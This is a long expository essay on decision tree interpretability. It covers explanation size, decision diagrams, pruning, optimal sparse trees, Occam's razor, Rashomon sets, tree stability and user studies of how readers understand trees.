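A reader might accept a reason that is only usually sufficient. In the example population, 85% of patients with a negative blood test are classified as healthy, so "negative test" alone is a fair short reason. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that such explanations are harder to compute. Even finding an irreducible explanation that guarantees the answer with a given probability is intractable in general, under the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.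 The difficulty seems to arise because an extra fact can lower the probability. In the example, adding that the patient is old lowers the probability of "no disease" from 85% to 50%. When the guarantee is full, an extra fact never weakens it, so a program can find an irreducible explanation by dropping facts one at a time. This method can fail with a partial guarantee, because a smaller set of facts may work even when no single fact can be dropped. The paper also identifies restricted kinds of tree for which the problem is tractable.

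### Subtrees that appear more than once

In the age-first disease tree, the blood test appears three times, each time with the same two answers below it. A tree has to repeat the test because its branches never rejoin. A decision diagram lets them rejoin, so it needs each block only once:

```
1. Age?                   old: go to 2.    middle-aged or young: go to 3.
2. Smoker?                yes: DISEASE.    no: go to 3.
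3. Blood test positive?   yes: DISEASE.    no: NO DISEASE.
```

This diagram has three tests and two answers, so it has five nodes instead of the tree's twelve. The compact tree also has five when its answers are merged the same way. Repetition therefore accounts for the whole difference in node count between the two trees.

Turning a tree into a diagram generally takes two operations. The merging rule combines identical subtrees into one. The elimination rule removes a test if all its branches lead to the same node. Neither removes the redundant tests described above. Every test in the compact disease tree separates some patients from others, so the elimination rule keeps all the tests, even though two of the tree's paths contain a redundant one.

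Repetition can make a tree much larger than its diagram. Suppose a rule predicts a disease if both signs in any one of k pairs are present. A tree that tests the pairs in turn has to repeat all the tests for the remaining pairs, once for patients without the first sign and once for those with the first sign but not the second. It needs 2^(k+1) − 2 tests, while the diagram needs 2k. With ten pairs, that is 2,046 tests against 20. Izza and colleagues gave the two-pair version to ITI and got the expected tree of six tests, in which the block for the second pair appears twice. They use the same family of functions to show that a tree can contain redundancy even when no node can be removed. A patient who has the first sign of every pair, but the second sign of only the last pair, goes through all 2k tests, although the last two would be enough to predict the disease. Merging the repeated blocks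 doesn't shorten her path, so with ten pairs she answers 20 questions in both the tree and the diagram.

The reductions in size are smaller on real data but still considerable. In *Decision Diagrams in Machine Learning*, Mues, Baesens and colleagues (2004) used rules that two programs had extracted from neural networks for credit scoring. The networks judged loan applicants in three datasets, one German and two from Benelux banks. For each of the six sets of rules, Mues and colleagues compared the smallest diagram that tests attributes in a fixed order with the tree that uses the same order, counting only tests. In one case there was nothing to merge, and both had seven tests. In the other five, the diagram was between 33.3% smaller (8 tests instead of 12) and 68.6% smaller (16 instead of 51).

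The comparison favours diagrams somewhat, because Mues and colleagues chose each order of tests to make the diagram as small as possible and then used the same order for the tree. The tree might have been smaller with an order chosen for it, or with different orders in different branches. Order also greatly affects the size of a diagram. The diagram for three pairs of signs needs six tests if both signs in each pair are tested before the next pair, but 14 if the first sign of every pair is tested before any of the second signs.

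Mues and colleagues considered all six diagrams concise enough to be easily understood and applied, a judgement based on size. Someone following a single patient through the merged disease diagram has no more to do than in the tree. But someone who wants to know which patients reach the blood test has to trace three routes back to the start. The tree shows each of those routes separately, but it needs more nodes.

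### Complexity inside the nodes

So far, the count has overstated what the reader needs. It can also understate it. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features with a cut-off, instead of looking at one feature at a time. The whole disease rule fits into a single oblique test. Give two points for a positive blood test, one for being old and one for smoking, and predict the disease if

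2 × (blood test) + (old) + (smoker) ≥ 2.

The resulting tree has one test and two leaves. It is smaller than every tree in the previous section by node count, depth or average path length, but the reader still has to consider three facts, three weights and a cut-off. The arithmetic is easy with whole-number points, but it would be hard with twenty laboratory values and weights such as 0.37, even though the tree would still have three nodes.

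Upadhya and Cohen note that oblique trees are hard to interpret on most datasets because each test involves many features. Limiting each test to two features helps, since a designer can then draw the boundary as a line on a graph.

There is a reasonable argument for Upadhya and Cohen's shape-function trees, which usually apply a curve to one feature per node. If a disease mostly affects infants and the elderly, an ordinary tree needs at least two tests on age, possibly far apart, and the reader has to combine them to see how age affects risk. A shape function shows the effect in one graph. Upadhya and Cohen also limit the complexity of each node by allowing at most three branches and, in the version that can use two features at once, penalizing nodes that do.

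Even so, we cannot tell from node counts whether the trade is a good one. Upadhya and Cohen prove that a shape-function tree can represent any ordinary binary tree with the same number of tests, so the smallest shape-function tree for a function never has more nodes than the smallest ordinary one, however complicated its curves are. They also prove that it can have far fewer, using a function that alternates between two answers along a single feature. An ordinary tree needs another cut-off each time the answer changes, while the shape-function tree needs only one node, with a curve that crosses the boundary each time. The reader sees just as many changes in both, so a fairer comparison would count those crossings or, for an oblique test, its features and weights.

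### Fewer attributes or fewer tests

Souza's explanation size counts the distinct attributes on a path, not the tests. Keeping this number low can conflict with keeping the tree shallow.

In an artificial group of 64 patients, numbered in order of arrival, every odd-numbered patient has the disease. The patients with the disease are also exactly those who have one of two recorded symptoms but not both. A tree that tests the two symptoms has seven nodes and a depth of 2, and every path uses two attributes. A tree that tests only the patient's number, with questions such as "Is the number above 32?", needs a separate leaf for each patient, because neighbouring patients always have different diagnoses. This tree needs 127 nodes and a depth of at least 6, but every path uses one attribute. The second tree is therefore better by explanation size, although no reader would prefer it.

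A compromise always exists. Let d be the smallest depth that any tree with ordinary cut-offs needs to classify n cases correctly. Some tree has the smallest possible maximum explanation size and also a depth of at most

2d + log₂ n.

The construction starts with a tree in which each test has one branch for every value of an attribute. Such a tree never needs to test an attribute twice on the same path, so its depth equals its explanation size. Let e be the smallest possible depth of such a tree. The construction then replaces each many-way test with a series of yes-or-no questions about cut-offs, arranged so that branches with many cases need few questions. A branch that receives a share s of the cases at its node needs at most log₂(1/s) questions, rounded up, plus one. Along any path the shares multiply to at least 1/n, so the logarithms add up to at most log₂ n. Rounding and the extra question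 add at most two for each attribute. The depth is therefore at most 2e + log₂ n, and e is at most d because a path cannot use more attributes than it has tests. A similar guarantee holds for the averages.

For the 64 patients, the limit is 2 × 2 + 6 = 10, and the tree that uses only patient numbers is within it, at a depth of 6. On larger datasets, the guarantee does less to ensure readability. With a million cases and a smallest possible depth of 4, the tree with the shortest explanations could be 27 tests deep. That may be acceptable if a computer classifies the cases and people read only the explanations, but not if a nurse has to follow the tree by hand.

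### What counts are still good for

Counts are still useful despite these faults. They are easy to compute and reproduce, and they are most reliable for comparing trees of the same kind on the same problem. If every test is a single cut-off on one feature and branches never rejoin, a tree with 150 nodes contains ten times as much to read as one with 15, even if some of it is redundant or repeated. A difference between 15 and 17 nodes is much less informative, because the amount of redundancy can easily outweigh it.

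A tree's depth also limits the length of its explanations, because an abductive explanation taken from a path can't be longer than the path. A tree of depth 4 with single-feature tests therefore never needs more than four conditions to justify an answer. But a long path can have a short explanation, as the thyroid path with 40 tests shows. To show how long the reasons are, researchers can report the average length of the abductive explanations next to the average path length, which takes less than a second to compute for most trees.

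## Can a tree be kept small without losing accuracy?

A tree can be kept small without losing accuracy, up to a point. A program that keeps adding tests will eventually fit every record it learned from, including chance details, so removing some tests often makes a tree more accurate on new cases. But a tree that is too small can't represent the pattern in the data, and its accuracy falls. The size at which this happens depends on the problem.

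### Pruning

Many programs grow a large tree and then prune it, which means replacing some of its branches with single leaves. CART compares the pruned versions of a tree by

cost = R + αL,

where R is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, L is the number of leaves, and α is the price of a leaf. The name for this method is cost-complexity pruning. If α is zero, extra leaves are free and the full tree wins. If α is very large, the best tree is a single leaf.

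Suppose a program grows the compact disease tree from the records of 1,000 patients. The records are noisy, so every leaf misclassifies some patients.

| Leaf | Patients | Have the disease | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test: DISEASE | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Negative, not old: NO DISEASE | 420 | 20 | 20 |
| Negative, old, smoker: DISEASE | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Negative, old, non-smoker: NO DISEASE | 90 | 15 | 15 |

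The tree makes 85 errors, so R is 0.085. Removing the smoking test puts the 180 old patients with negative results in one leaf. Of these patients, 75 have the disease and 105 do not, so the leaf predicts "no disease" and makes 75 errors, compared with 45 for the two separate leaves. Both branches of the age test then predict "no disease", so removing that test too adds no errors. The remaining tree has one test and two leaves, and makes 115 errors.

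The penalized error is 0.085 + 4α for the full tree and 0.115 + 2α for the pruned tree, and the two are equal when α is 0.015. At α = 0.01, the full tree has the lower penalized error (0.125 versus 0.135), so the branch is kept. At α = 0.02, the pruned tree has the lower one (0.155 versus 0.165), so the branch is removed. To justify keeping the branch at that α, each of its two extra leaves would have to prevent 20 errors on average, but together they prevent only 30.

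The formula treats all errors as equal. The pruned tree makes only 30 more errors, but it misses 60 old smokers with the disease while correctly clearing 30 without it. A hospital that considers a missed case worse than a false alarm would have to weight missed cases more heavily before pruning.

CART chooses α by cross-validation. It repeatedly sets aside part of the data, grows and prunes a tree on the rest, and checks which value of α gives the fewest errors on the part set aside. C4.5, a widely used program that Ross Quinlan published in 1993, estimates an upper bound on the error rate with and without each branch, and removes the branch if doing so does not raise the bound.

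Description length is another way to set the penalty for a leaf. In the coding scheme from the comparison of the two disease trees, the full tree takes 17 bits and the pruned tree takes 7. The sender must also list the patients that the tree gets wrong. The full tree gets 85 of 1,000 patients wrong and the pruned tree gets 115 wrong, which takes about 95 more bits to list. The branch therefore adds 10 bits to the tree but saves about 95 in the list of errors, so the program keeps it. With a tenth of the patients and the same error rates, the branch would save only about 9 bits, and the program would prune it. *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning* (Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal, 1995) compared pruning by description length with three other methods and reported that it gave good accuracy and small trees and ran fast.

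Pruning often improves accuracy as well as readability. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) compares pruned and unpruned C4.5 trees on 13 datasets. The pruned trees were smaller on every dataset. Their mean accuracy on new cases was higher on nine, the same to one decimal place on three, and slightly lower on one. On credit-rating data, pruning cut the average tree from 118 nodes to 51 and raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.1%.

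### Trees that fit on a screen

Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2012), in *Comprehensive Decision Tree Models in Bioinformatics*, went further and required every tree to fit in a window of 1,280 by 800 pixels. Their program adjusts the pruning until the diagram fits. If pruning isn't enough, it restricts tests to two outcomes and then requires more cases in each leaf, without using accuracy to guide any of these steps.

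They compared these trees with the default output of C4.5 on 40 standard datasets and 31 from bioinformatics, and concluded that the small trees performed about as well overall. On German credit data, the average number of leaves fell from 89 to 7 and accuracy rose slightly, from 71.0% to 71.9%. On heart-rhythm data, the average number of leaves fell from 41 to 10 and accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.6%.

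Accuracy fell much more on some datasets. On hearing-disorder data, it fell from 77.3% to 66.3% when the tree shrank from 30 leaves to 9. A tree with nine leaves can predict at most nine of the 24 classes in these data. The same limit applies to a dataset of printed capital letters. The default tree had 1,165 leaves, while the small one had fewer than 13 on average, too few to predict even half of the alphabet. This limit cannot explain every loss, though. On car-insurance data with seven classes, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 64.1%, even though the small tree had about 13 leaves.

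Limiting a tree's size is therefore safest when there are only a few possible answers. Even then, someone has to check the tree's accuracy on new cases, because a program that measures only the tree diagram cannot detect a loss of accuracy.

### Why programs rarely find the smallest tree

Pruning can only cut back the tree that a program has already grown. A different tree, with another test at the root, might be both smaller and more accurate, but there are too many possible trees to try them all. With 20 possible tests, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways to fill in a single tree shape that has room for ten tests.

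Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal binary decision tree, one that identifies every case with the fewest tests on average, is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for doing it is unlikely to exist. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) conclude from this in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* that every known fast algorithm, including CART, returns a worse tree than necessary on at least some problems.

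CART and C4.5 avoid the search by being greedy. They pick the test that looks best at the root, divide the cases accordingly, and repeat the process in each group without revising earlier choices. CART judges a test by Gini impurity, which for two classes is

2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of cases in one class. The impurity is 0 if all cases in a group belong to the same class and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. The program looks for the test with the lowest average impurity in the resulting groups, weighted by their size.

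This can go badly wrong when tests are useful only in combination. Consider again the 64 patients who have the disease if they have exactly one of two symptoms, and suppose that all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For each symptom, half of the patients with it have the disease, and so do half of those without it, so testing for either one leaves the impurity at 0.5. But the records also include patient numbers, and splitting off patient 1 creates a group of one with no impurity, which lowers the average to 0.492. A greedy program without safeguards therefore puts the patient number at the root, although a tree with seven nodes could classify everyone by their symptoms. Requiring several patients in each leaf would block this particular split, but testing for either symptom alone would still not reduce the impurity.

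### Do smaller trees predict better?

People may prefer a small tree because it may be easier to read or because it may predict new cases more accurately. The second reason is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the same facts. Webb's testable version, which he calls the Occam thesis, is that if two plausible classifiers give the same answers on the training data, the simpler one will more often be right on new cases.

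Size alone does not determine accuracy, since the two disease trees differ in size but are equally accurate on any data. It is still unclear whether size is a good indicator of which tree is more accurate when two trees fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on other data.

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, answered this question for very small problems by building every tree that fit the training data. In their main example, a case has five yes-or-no features and is positive if X, Y and Z are all true, or if A and B are both true. In each of 100 trials, they took a random 20 of the 32 possible cases for training, built every tree that classified all 20 correctly, and tested those trees on the other 12. They measured a tree's size by the number of tests it contains, and the smallest tree that classifies all 32 cases correctly has size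 8.

On average, more than 5,000 trees with 13 tests fitted the same 20 training cases, but only about 67 of these also classified the other 12 cases correctly. From seven tests upward, the average error rose steadily with size until the trees became very large. Among the smallest trees, however, those with five tests were more accurate on average than those with four, and those with seven were more accurate than those with six.

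Murphy and Pazzani checked whether unrepresentative training sets had caused this, and found the same general pattern without them. They also trained on 31 cases and tested on the one remaining. The smallest trees failed here because no tree with fewer than eight tests can represent the rule. If such a tree gets all 31 training cases right, it must get the remaining one wrong.

For simpler rules, such as "A is true" or "A and B are both true", the smallest trees were the most accurate, which suggests that preferring small trees works well when the truth is simple. Even for the five-feature rule, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the better one, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in size. There were exceptions. When the smallest fitting tree had six tests, a random tree with eight tests, the true size, was more accurate 56% of the time. But when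 the smallest fitting tree had five tests, it was the better choice against larger trees of any size. Murphy and Pazzani still advise choosing the simpler tree when nothing is known about the problem.

Webb tested the thesis on real data by making trees larger. His program looks for regions that a C4.5 tree labels even though they contain no training cases. In his illustration, the tree predicts "positive" whenever a measurement A is at most 5, because all three training cases in that range are positive. Those three cases also have values of at most 5 on another measurement, B, and all five training cases with B above 5 are negative. A new case with a low A and a high B therefore resembles the positive cases on A and the negative cases on B.

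The program measures the support for each answer as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of similar training cases and P is the number of them with that answer. The support for "positive" is 4/5 = 0.80, and for "negative" it is 6/7 = 0.86, so the program adds a test on B and changes the answer in that region. The tree grows but classifies all the training cases as before.

This typically made the trees about 50% larger. Mean accuracy on new cases rose on 12 of the 13 datasets for both pruned and unpruned trees, though many of the gains were small and some were not statistically significant. On a heart-disease dataset, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.4% while the unpruned tree grew from 67 nodes to 100. A reader might reasonably prefer the smaller, slightly less accurate tree. Webb still supports pruning where the data justify it, and accepts that simple models are easier to understand, communicate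 and use.

The theoretical case for the Occam thesis is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a learner chooses from a fixed list of H trees and finds one that fits all n training cases. The probability that some tree on the list fits them all by luck, although its true error rate is above ε, is at most

H(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 1,000 trees, 100 cases and an error rate of 10%, the bound is about 2.7%, so the learner can be fairly confident in a tree that fits. With a million trees, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. There are fewer small trees than large ones, so the guarantee is stronger for a learner that considers only small trees. But it would be just as strong for any list of 1,000 enormous trees chosen in advance. Webb makes this objection to the published proofs, and *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* agrees that learning algorithms of this kind do not justify Occam's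 razor. It attributes the same conclusion to Judea Pearl's work from 1978.

*Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* (2001) defends Occam's razor against the experiments that measured simplicity by node count. It reports that the razor has empirical support if simplicity means the length of the message that encodes a hypothesis. This does not fully answer Webb, who had already noted that the usual description-length methods would reject his extra branches, even though those branches improved accuracy. A defence based on message length also gives little support to anyone who reports only a node count.

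### Searching for the best small tree

Since about 2017, researchers have returned to searching for the best possible tree, which greedy programs do not attempt. OSDT (Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, 2019) and its successor GOSDT (2020) minimise the same quantity as cost-complexity pruning, R + αL, but over all possible trees instead of only the pruned versions of one tree. If the search finishes, they guarantee the lowest value of that quantity on the training data. The problem is still NP-hard, so the programs depend on bounds, which are proofs that whole groups of trees cannot contain the best one.

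Some of these bounds are easy to derive for the 1,000 patients above, with α set at 0.01:

- A tree with L leaves costs at least 0.01L, even if it makes no errors. The disease tree costs 0.125, so no tree with more than 12 leaves can beat it.
- Splitting a leaf in two adds 0.01 to the cost, so it must prevent at least 10 errors to be worthwhile. A leaf with fewer than 10 errors never needs another test.
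- If two tests send all but five patients the same way, swapping one for the other changes at most five answers. Once the program knows the best tree that starts with one of them, it has a close estimate for the other.

Nemecek and colleagues list these three kinds of bounds among GOSDT's features. A higher α tightens the first two, so searching for a small tree is faster than searching for a large one.

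The gains over greedy trees seem real but modest. Nemecek and colleagues cite a method by Hua and colleagues (2022) that, on 21 datasets, improved accuracy over earlier methods by 3.6% on training data and 2.8% on test data. It also handled a dataset with more than 245,000 cases, using just under 2,000 core-hours. The tree with the best training score may not do best on new cases, and its score is guaranteed to be the best only among the trees that the designer allows. The wider trees of Park and colleagues, for instance, did best on average among single trees of the same depth.

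Small trees also lose some accuracy compared with models too complex for people to read. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) compared optimal trees with complex models, with the same limit on how much predictions could differ between social groups. The best complex models were about 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new cases, but the trees more reliably treated the groups almost equally.

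A tree with high overall accuracy can also contain a bad rule. Nemecek and colleagues therefore measure leaf accuracy, the accuracy of a tree's worst leaf. In the example above, the full disease tree is right for 91.5% of patients, but its rule for old smokers is right for only 60 of 90, so its leaf accuracy is 67%. The pruned tree is right for 88.5% of patients, but its worse leaf is right for 505 of 600, so its leaf accuracy is 84%. A doctor who remembers one rule from the full tree might remember its least accurate one.

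Nemecek and colleagues search for trees with the highest leaf accuracy. On one dataset, a CART tree had a leaf that was right for 57.1% of new cases. Their tree had similar overall accuracy, but its worst leaf was right for 86.5%. On data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, their shallow tree was right less than 65% of the time. A CART tree of the same depth was right just under 67% of the time, and XGBoost, which combines many trees, just over 68%.

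Attaching a separate XGBoost model to each leaf can recover most of the lost accuracy. The combined model does almost as well as XGBoost alone, but the tree no longer fully explains its predictions. When the attached model disagrees with its leaf, the rule the reader sees did not produce the prediction.

### When an accurate simple model should exist

On many problems, a large number of different models perform almost equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses contradict each other about a murder. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose performance is close to the best. In 2022, Xin and colleagues developed a way to list the whole set for decision trees, according to *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023).

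Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues use this set to estimate how likely it is that the candidate models include a simpler one with competitive accuracy, as Jo and colleagues describe it. The intuition is that if only one complicated model predicts well, a small tree would match its predictions only by coincidence, but if thousands of very different models predict well, some small tree is much more likely to be close to one of them. Rudin also uses this reasoning in her case for readable models in high-stakes decisions.

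The argument works only if the models perform equally well on new cases. Murphy and Pazzani found thousands of trees that fitted the same 20 training cases perfectly, but most of them misclassified some of the other 12. When many models fit a small training set, there may simply be too little data to choose between them.

The argument also depends on having a family of simple models that can come close to the good ones. This is plausible for a table of medical records, where a single column such as age or a blood result carries much of the information, but much less plausible for raw images. If a cat in a photograph moves a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel changes, so a short series of tests on individual pixels reveals little about whether the photograph shows a cat. Text has a similar problem, because the effect of a word such as "not" depends on the words around it. A huge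 number of neural networks may classify images almost equally well without any small tree over pixels doing so. A tree that tested features such as "has whiskers" could still be small, but another model would have to detect the whiskers.

### The same data, a different tree

A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model, but it also makes the choice of model unstable. If several trees score almost the same, a few new records can change which one scores best. The new tree may be as small and accurate as the old one but use different tests.

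Using data on 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, Bertsimas and Digalakis trained a CART tree on half of the available training data and then retrained it on all of them, with depth limited to 4 both times. The first tree had a depth of 4 and used five features, and the second had a depth of 2 and used two. A doctor who had used the first tree's five features to explain why tumours return would have had to explain why most of those features were missing from the second tree. A tree's tests show that its features are sufficient for a certain level of accuracy, not that other features are unimportant.

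Bertsimas and Digalakis measure instability by the distance between trees. To compare two paths, they add up how much the permitted values of each feature differ, as a share of all its possible values, and add a penalty if the paths give different answers. They then pair the paths of the two trees so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each path left over in the larger tree adds a weight that depends on how much of each tested feature's range the path covers.

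The compact and age-first disease trees have one identical path. Three other pairs of paths differ by 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, for a total of 1.5. The age-first tree has three unmatched paths with a combined weight of 3, so the distance between the trees is 4.5. With the penalty that Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest, the upper limit for trees of depth 3 is 96, so the distance is about 4.7% of that limit, even though the two trees always produce the same prediction. Bertsimas and Digalakis criticise older measures for treating logically equivalent trees as different. Their own measure avoids this when two trees contain the same paths in a different order, but not when the paths differ. Treating the two disease trees as different may be appropriate for a reader, since the reasons for a prediction differ between them.

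The two sarcoma trees were 11.21% of the maximum distance apart. This is large, since moving every cut-off in a tree by half of its feature's range, on average, produces a distance of only about 12.5%. Their own method gave two trees that used the same features and were 0.18% apart, with only one cut-off slightly moved. They expect that a physician who had been using the earlier tree would probably trust the later one, but they did not measure this.

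The method trains many trees on random samples of an early batch of data and many more on random samples of the full data. For each of the later trees, it calculates the average distance from the early trees and the accuracy on separate data. It discards a later tree if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The user chooses among the remaining trees, of which there were about five on average across six medical datasets.

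The most stable of the remaining trees was 38% closer to the early trees than the most accurate one was, but its AUC was 4.6% lower (0.763 instead of 0.80). AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Both trees came from the new method, so the 38% is not an improvement over ordinary CART. On three of the six datasets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than a CART tree chosen by cross-validation. Bertsimas and Digalakis also allow the test data to be used to choose among the trees, which would make the reported accuracy somewhat optimistic.

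The stable trees were also smaller, averaging 43.5 nodes compared with 55.9 for the most accurate trees. Earlier research had found that models that add up weighted inputs become less stable when they use fewer inputs. But in these trees, stability and small size mostly went together, and trees with both were less accurate.

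## Do people understand smaller trees better?

In experiments, people usually answer questions faster with smaller trees and rate them as easier to understand. The evidence that they also make fewer mistakes is mixed. In the most detailed experiment, which used trees with at most 11 leaves, the number of tests a reader had to follow affected speed more consistently than the size of the tree did.

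### Two experiments from 2011

Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed students pairs of models and asked which one in each pair was more understandable. Three of the programs that produced the models learn trees, and three learn rules. There were 50 students according to Piltaver and colleagues, but 100 according to other accounts.

Allahyari and Lavesson turned the answers into a ranking with the analytic hierarchy process, which derives a score for each option from judgements about pairs. If readers judge model A to be twice as understandable as B, and B three times as understandable as C, the scores are in the ratio 6:3:1, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when scaled to sum to 1. Real judgements are rarely this consistent, so the method looks for the scores that fit them best.

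The students found trees more understandable than rules. The effect of size depended on the dataset. The students found more complex models harder to understand on a dataset about fitting contact lenses. On a dataset about labour agreements, greater complexity did not reduce understanding and, according to Allahyari and Lavesson, "may have even increased it through providing more steps" (quoted in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, 2018). Allahyari and Lavesson thought the results differed because the students knew little about contact lenses. That is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the effect of prior knowledge from the effects of the many other differences between the datasets. It also recorded only the students' opinions and did not test whether they could use the models they preferred.

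Huysmans and colleagues did check this, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). They gave 51 business students with no experience of any of the formats three kinds of task: classify a case, decide whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. For the two disease trees, the answer to the last question would be yes, but a reader would have to compare their predictions for every kind of patient to be sure. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and the students' confidence in their answers.

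With larger models, the students were less accurate, slower and less confident. They also found questions about a model's logic considerably harder than classifying a case, and they could tell which questions were hard.

Later authors disagree about what these two experiments found. Alex Freitas, in a 2014 position paper on comprehensible models, took them as evidence that people find larger models more comprehensible. In Allahyari and Lavesson's experiment, this is true of the labour data but not the contact lens data. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, cite the negative correlation between size and comprehensibility as a sign that people dislike oversimplified models, but a negative correlation means that people found the smaller models easier.

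Freitas seems to have misread Huysmans and colleagues. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* and Piltaver and colleagues separately report that performance in the Huysmans experiment got worse as models grew. That experiment therefore supports the preference for small models, and the other experiment supports it on one of two datasets.

### The same rules in a table

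Huysmans and colleagues were mainly interested in format. They compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, which use weighted sums. A decision table lists the combinations of conditions with the answer for each. The compact disease tree becomes this table, where a dash means that the fact doesn't matter:

| Blood test | Old? | Smoker? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
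| Positive | – | – | Disease |
| Negative | No | – | No disease |
| Negative | Yes | Yes | Disease |
| Negative | Yes | No | No disease |

The table has one row for each path in the tree, and the same nine conditions. Exactly one row applies to each patient, so the order of the rows doesn't matter.

The students answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats. In a vote after the test, they also preferred tables for ease of use. Huysmans and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that different formats suit different tasks.

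The disease table and the disease tree have the same number of rules and conditions, so counting either could not predict which format is easier to understand. Business students may find tables easier than other people do, since they probably read more spreadsheets than tree diagrams. A table also becomes unwieldy when a model uses many attributes, because each attribute needs a column even if only a few rules use it.

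### Ninety-eight questions about animals

Piltaver and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to separate the effects of different properties of a tree. They recruited data-mining and artificial-intelligence researchers from an institute in Slovenia, and staff and students from a computing department in Croatia. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered all 98 questions and the other 17 answered only the first set. The 52 were 26 students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, 19 experts with doctorates in data mining, and 7 other computing specialists with little or no experience with trees.

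All the trees classified animals as mammals, birds, fish, amphibians, reptiles, molluscs or insects, from facts such as whether they have feathers or lay eggs. This kept the subject familiar to everyone. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, and their tests had two, three or four outcomes. There were six tasks:

| Task | What respondents did | Questions | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
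| Classify | Find the tree's answer for an animal | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which facts would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall into another class | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find an unusual property within a class, such as being a bird that cannot fly | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |
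| Compare | Judge which of two trees is more comprehensible, and by how much | 8 | – | – |
| Rate | Rate the comprehensibility of one tree from 1 to 5 | 11 | – | – |

Several precautions make the results easier to trust than those of a simple survey. Each task began with instructions and a practice question that respondents had to answer correctly before continuing. The order of questions within a task varied between respondents so that practice would not favour particular trees. The opinion questions came last, when even beginners had used the trees dozens of times. For most comparisons, Piltaver and colleagues looked at how the same person did on two questions that differed in only one property, which removes the effect of differences in reading speed.

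Question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer a question, had the most consistent effect. In the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which only the question depth increased. Respondents were significantly slower in 13 of these and rated the question significantly harder in 16, but their accuracy did not change. In the other tasks, accuracy fell as questions got deeper, but the drop was not statistically significant.

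The number of leaves had a smaller effect. More leaves made people slower and made questions seem harder, but only on non-trivial questions. If the answer was near the root, the rest of the tree made little difference. The number of outcomes per test also had no effect on trivial questions, but it slowed people down on more complex ones.

Piltaver and colleagues conclude that, of the properties they studied, question depth affects comprehensibility most. Their evidence is mainly that more of its effects were significant, with lower p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the property had no effect.) This shows that the effect is consistent, but not necessarily that it is large. The comparison also depends on how much each property was varied, since one more level of depth and a few more leaves have no common unit.

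In the explanation task, deeper questions took longer partly because respondents had to click once for every level of question depth. Every question in the classification task needed only one click, so its results are better evidence that longer paths take longer to read.

### Why ratings follow the leaves

Question depth predicted speed better than the number of leaves did. But when respondents rated the difficulty of 11 whole trees, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of outcomes per test.

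These results are compatible because the respondents did different tasks. People rating a tree consider all of it, with no particular question whose depth could matter, while people classifying an animal follow one path through the tree.

Suppose a program extends the compact disease tree by putting a 50-leaf subtree in place of the branch for patients with negative blood tests. Someone rating the tree now has 51 rules to consider instead of four. A nurse whose patient tested positive still answers one question. If the patient tested negative, the nurse's work increases, but usually much less than the number of rules, because a tree's size can grow much faster than the length of its paths, as Lipton noted.

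Large trees also tend to have longer paths, so someone who compares only average response times for small and large trees will find that size matters. Piltaver and colleagues could separate size from path length because they asked both shallow and deep questions about the same tree, so differences in response time between those questions could not be due to tree size.

The importance of tree size also varied between their own tasks. The effects of leaf count and question depth differed less in the validation and discovery tasks than in the classification and explanation tasks. To find an unusual kind of bird, a reader has to look for every leaf labelled "bird", so extra leaves give her more to search.

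The number of leaves predicted the ratings better than the number of nodes did because some of the trees had tests with three or four outcomes. A binary tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so if all the trees had been binary, the two counts would have had exactly the same correlation with any set of ratings. A tree with nine leaves has 17 nodes if every test has two outcomes but only 13 if every test has three, so going by node count, the tree with three-outcome tests should be easier to understand.

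Respondents disagreed when they compared a nine-leaf tree whose tests had three outcomes with its binary version. 42% saw little or no difference, and the rest had clear preferences but split evenly between the two trees. An average would hide this disagreement, which may explain why the number of outcomes had so little effect on the ratings.

Depth by itself mattered even less. Respondents compared two nine-leaf trees with three-way tests, one with a depth of 2 and the other with a depth of 4. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally comprehensible, the average answer was 0.15. About 35% saw no difference, and the 29% who saw more than a slight difference were split roughly equally on which tree was more comprehensible.

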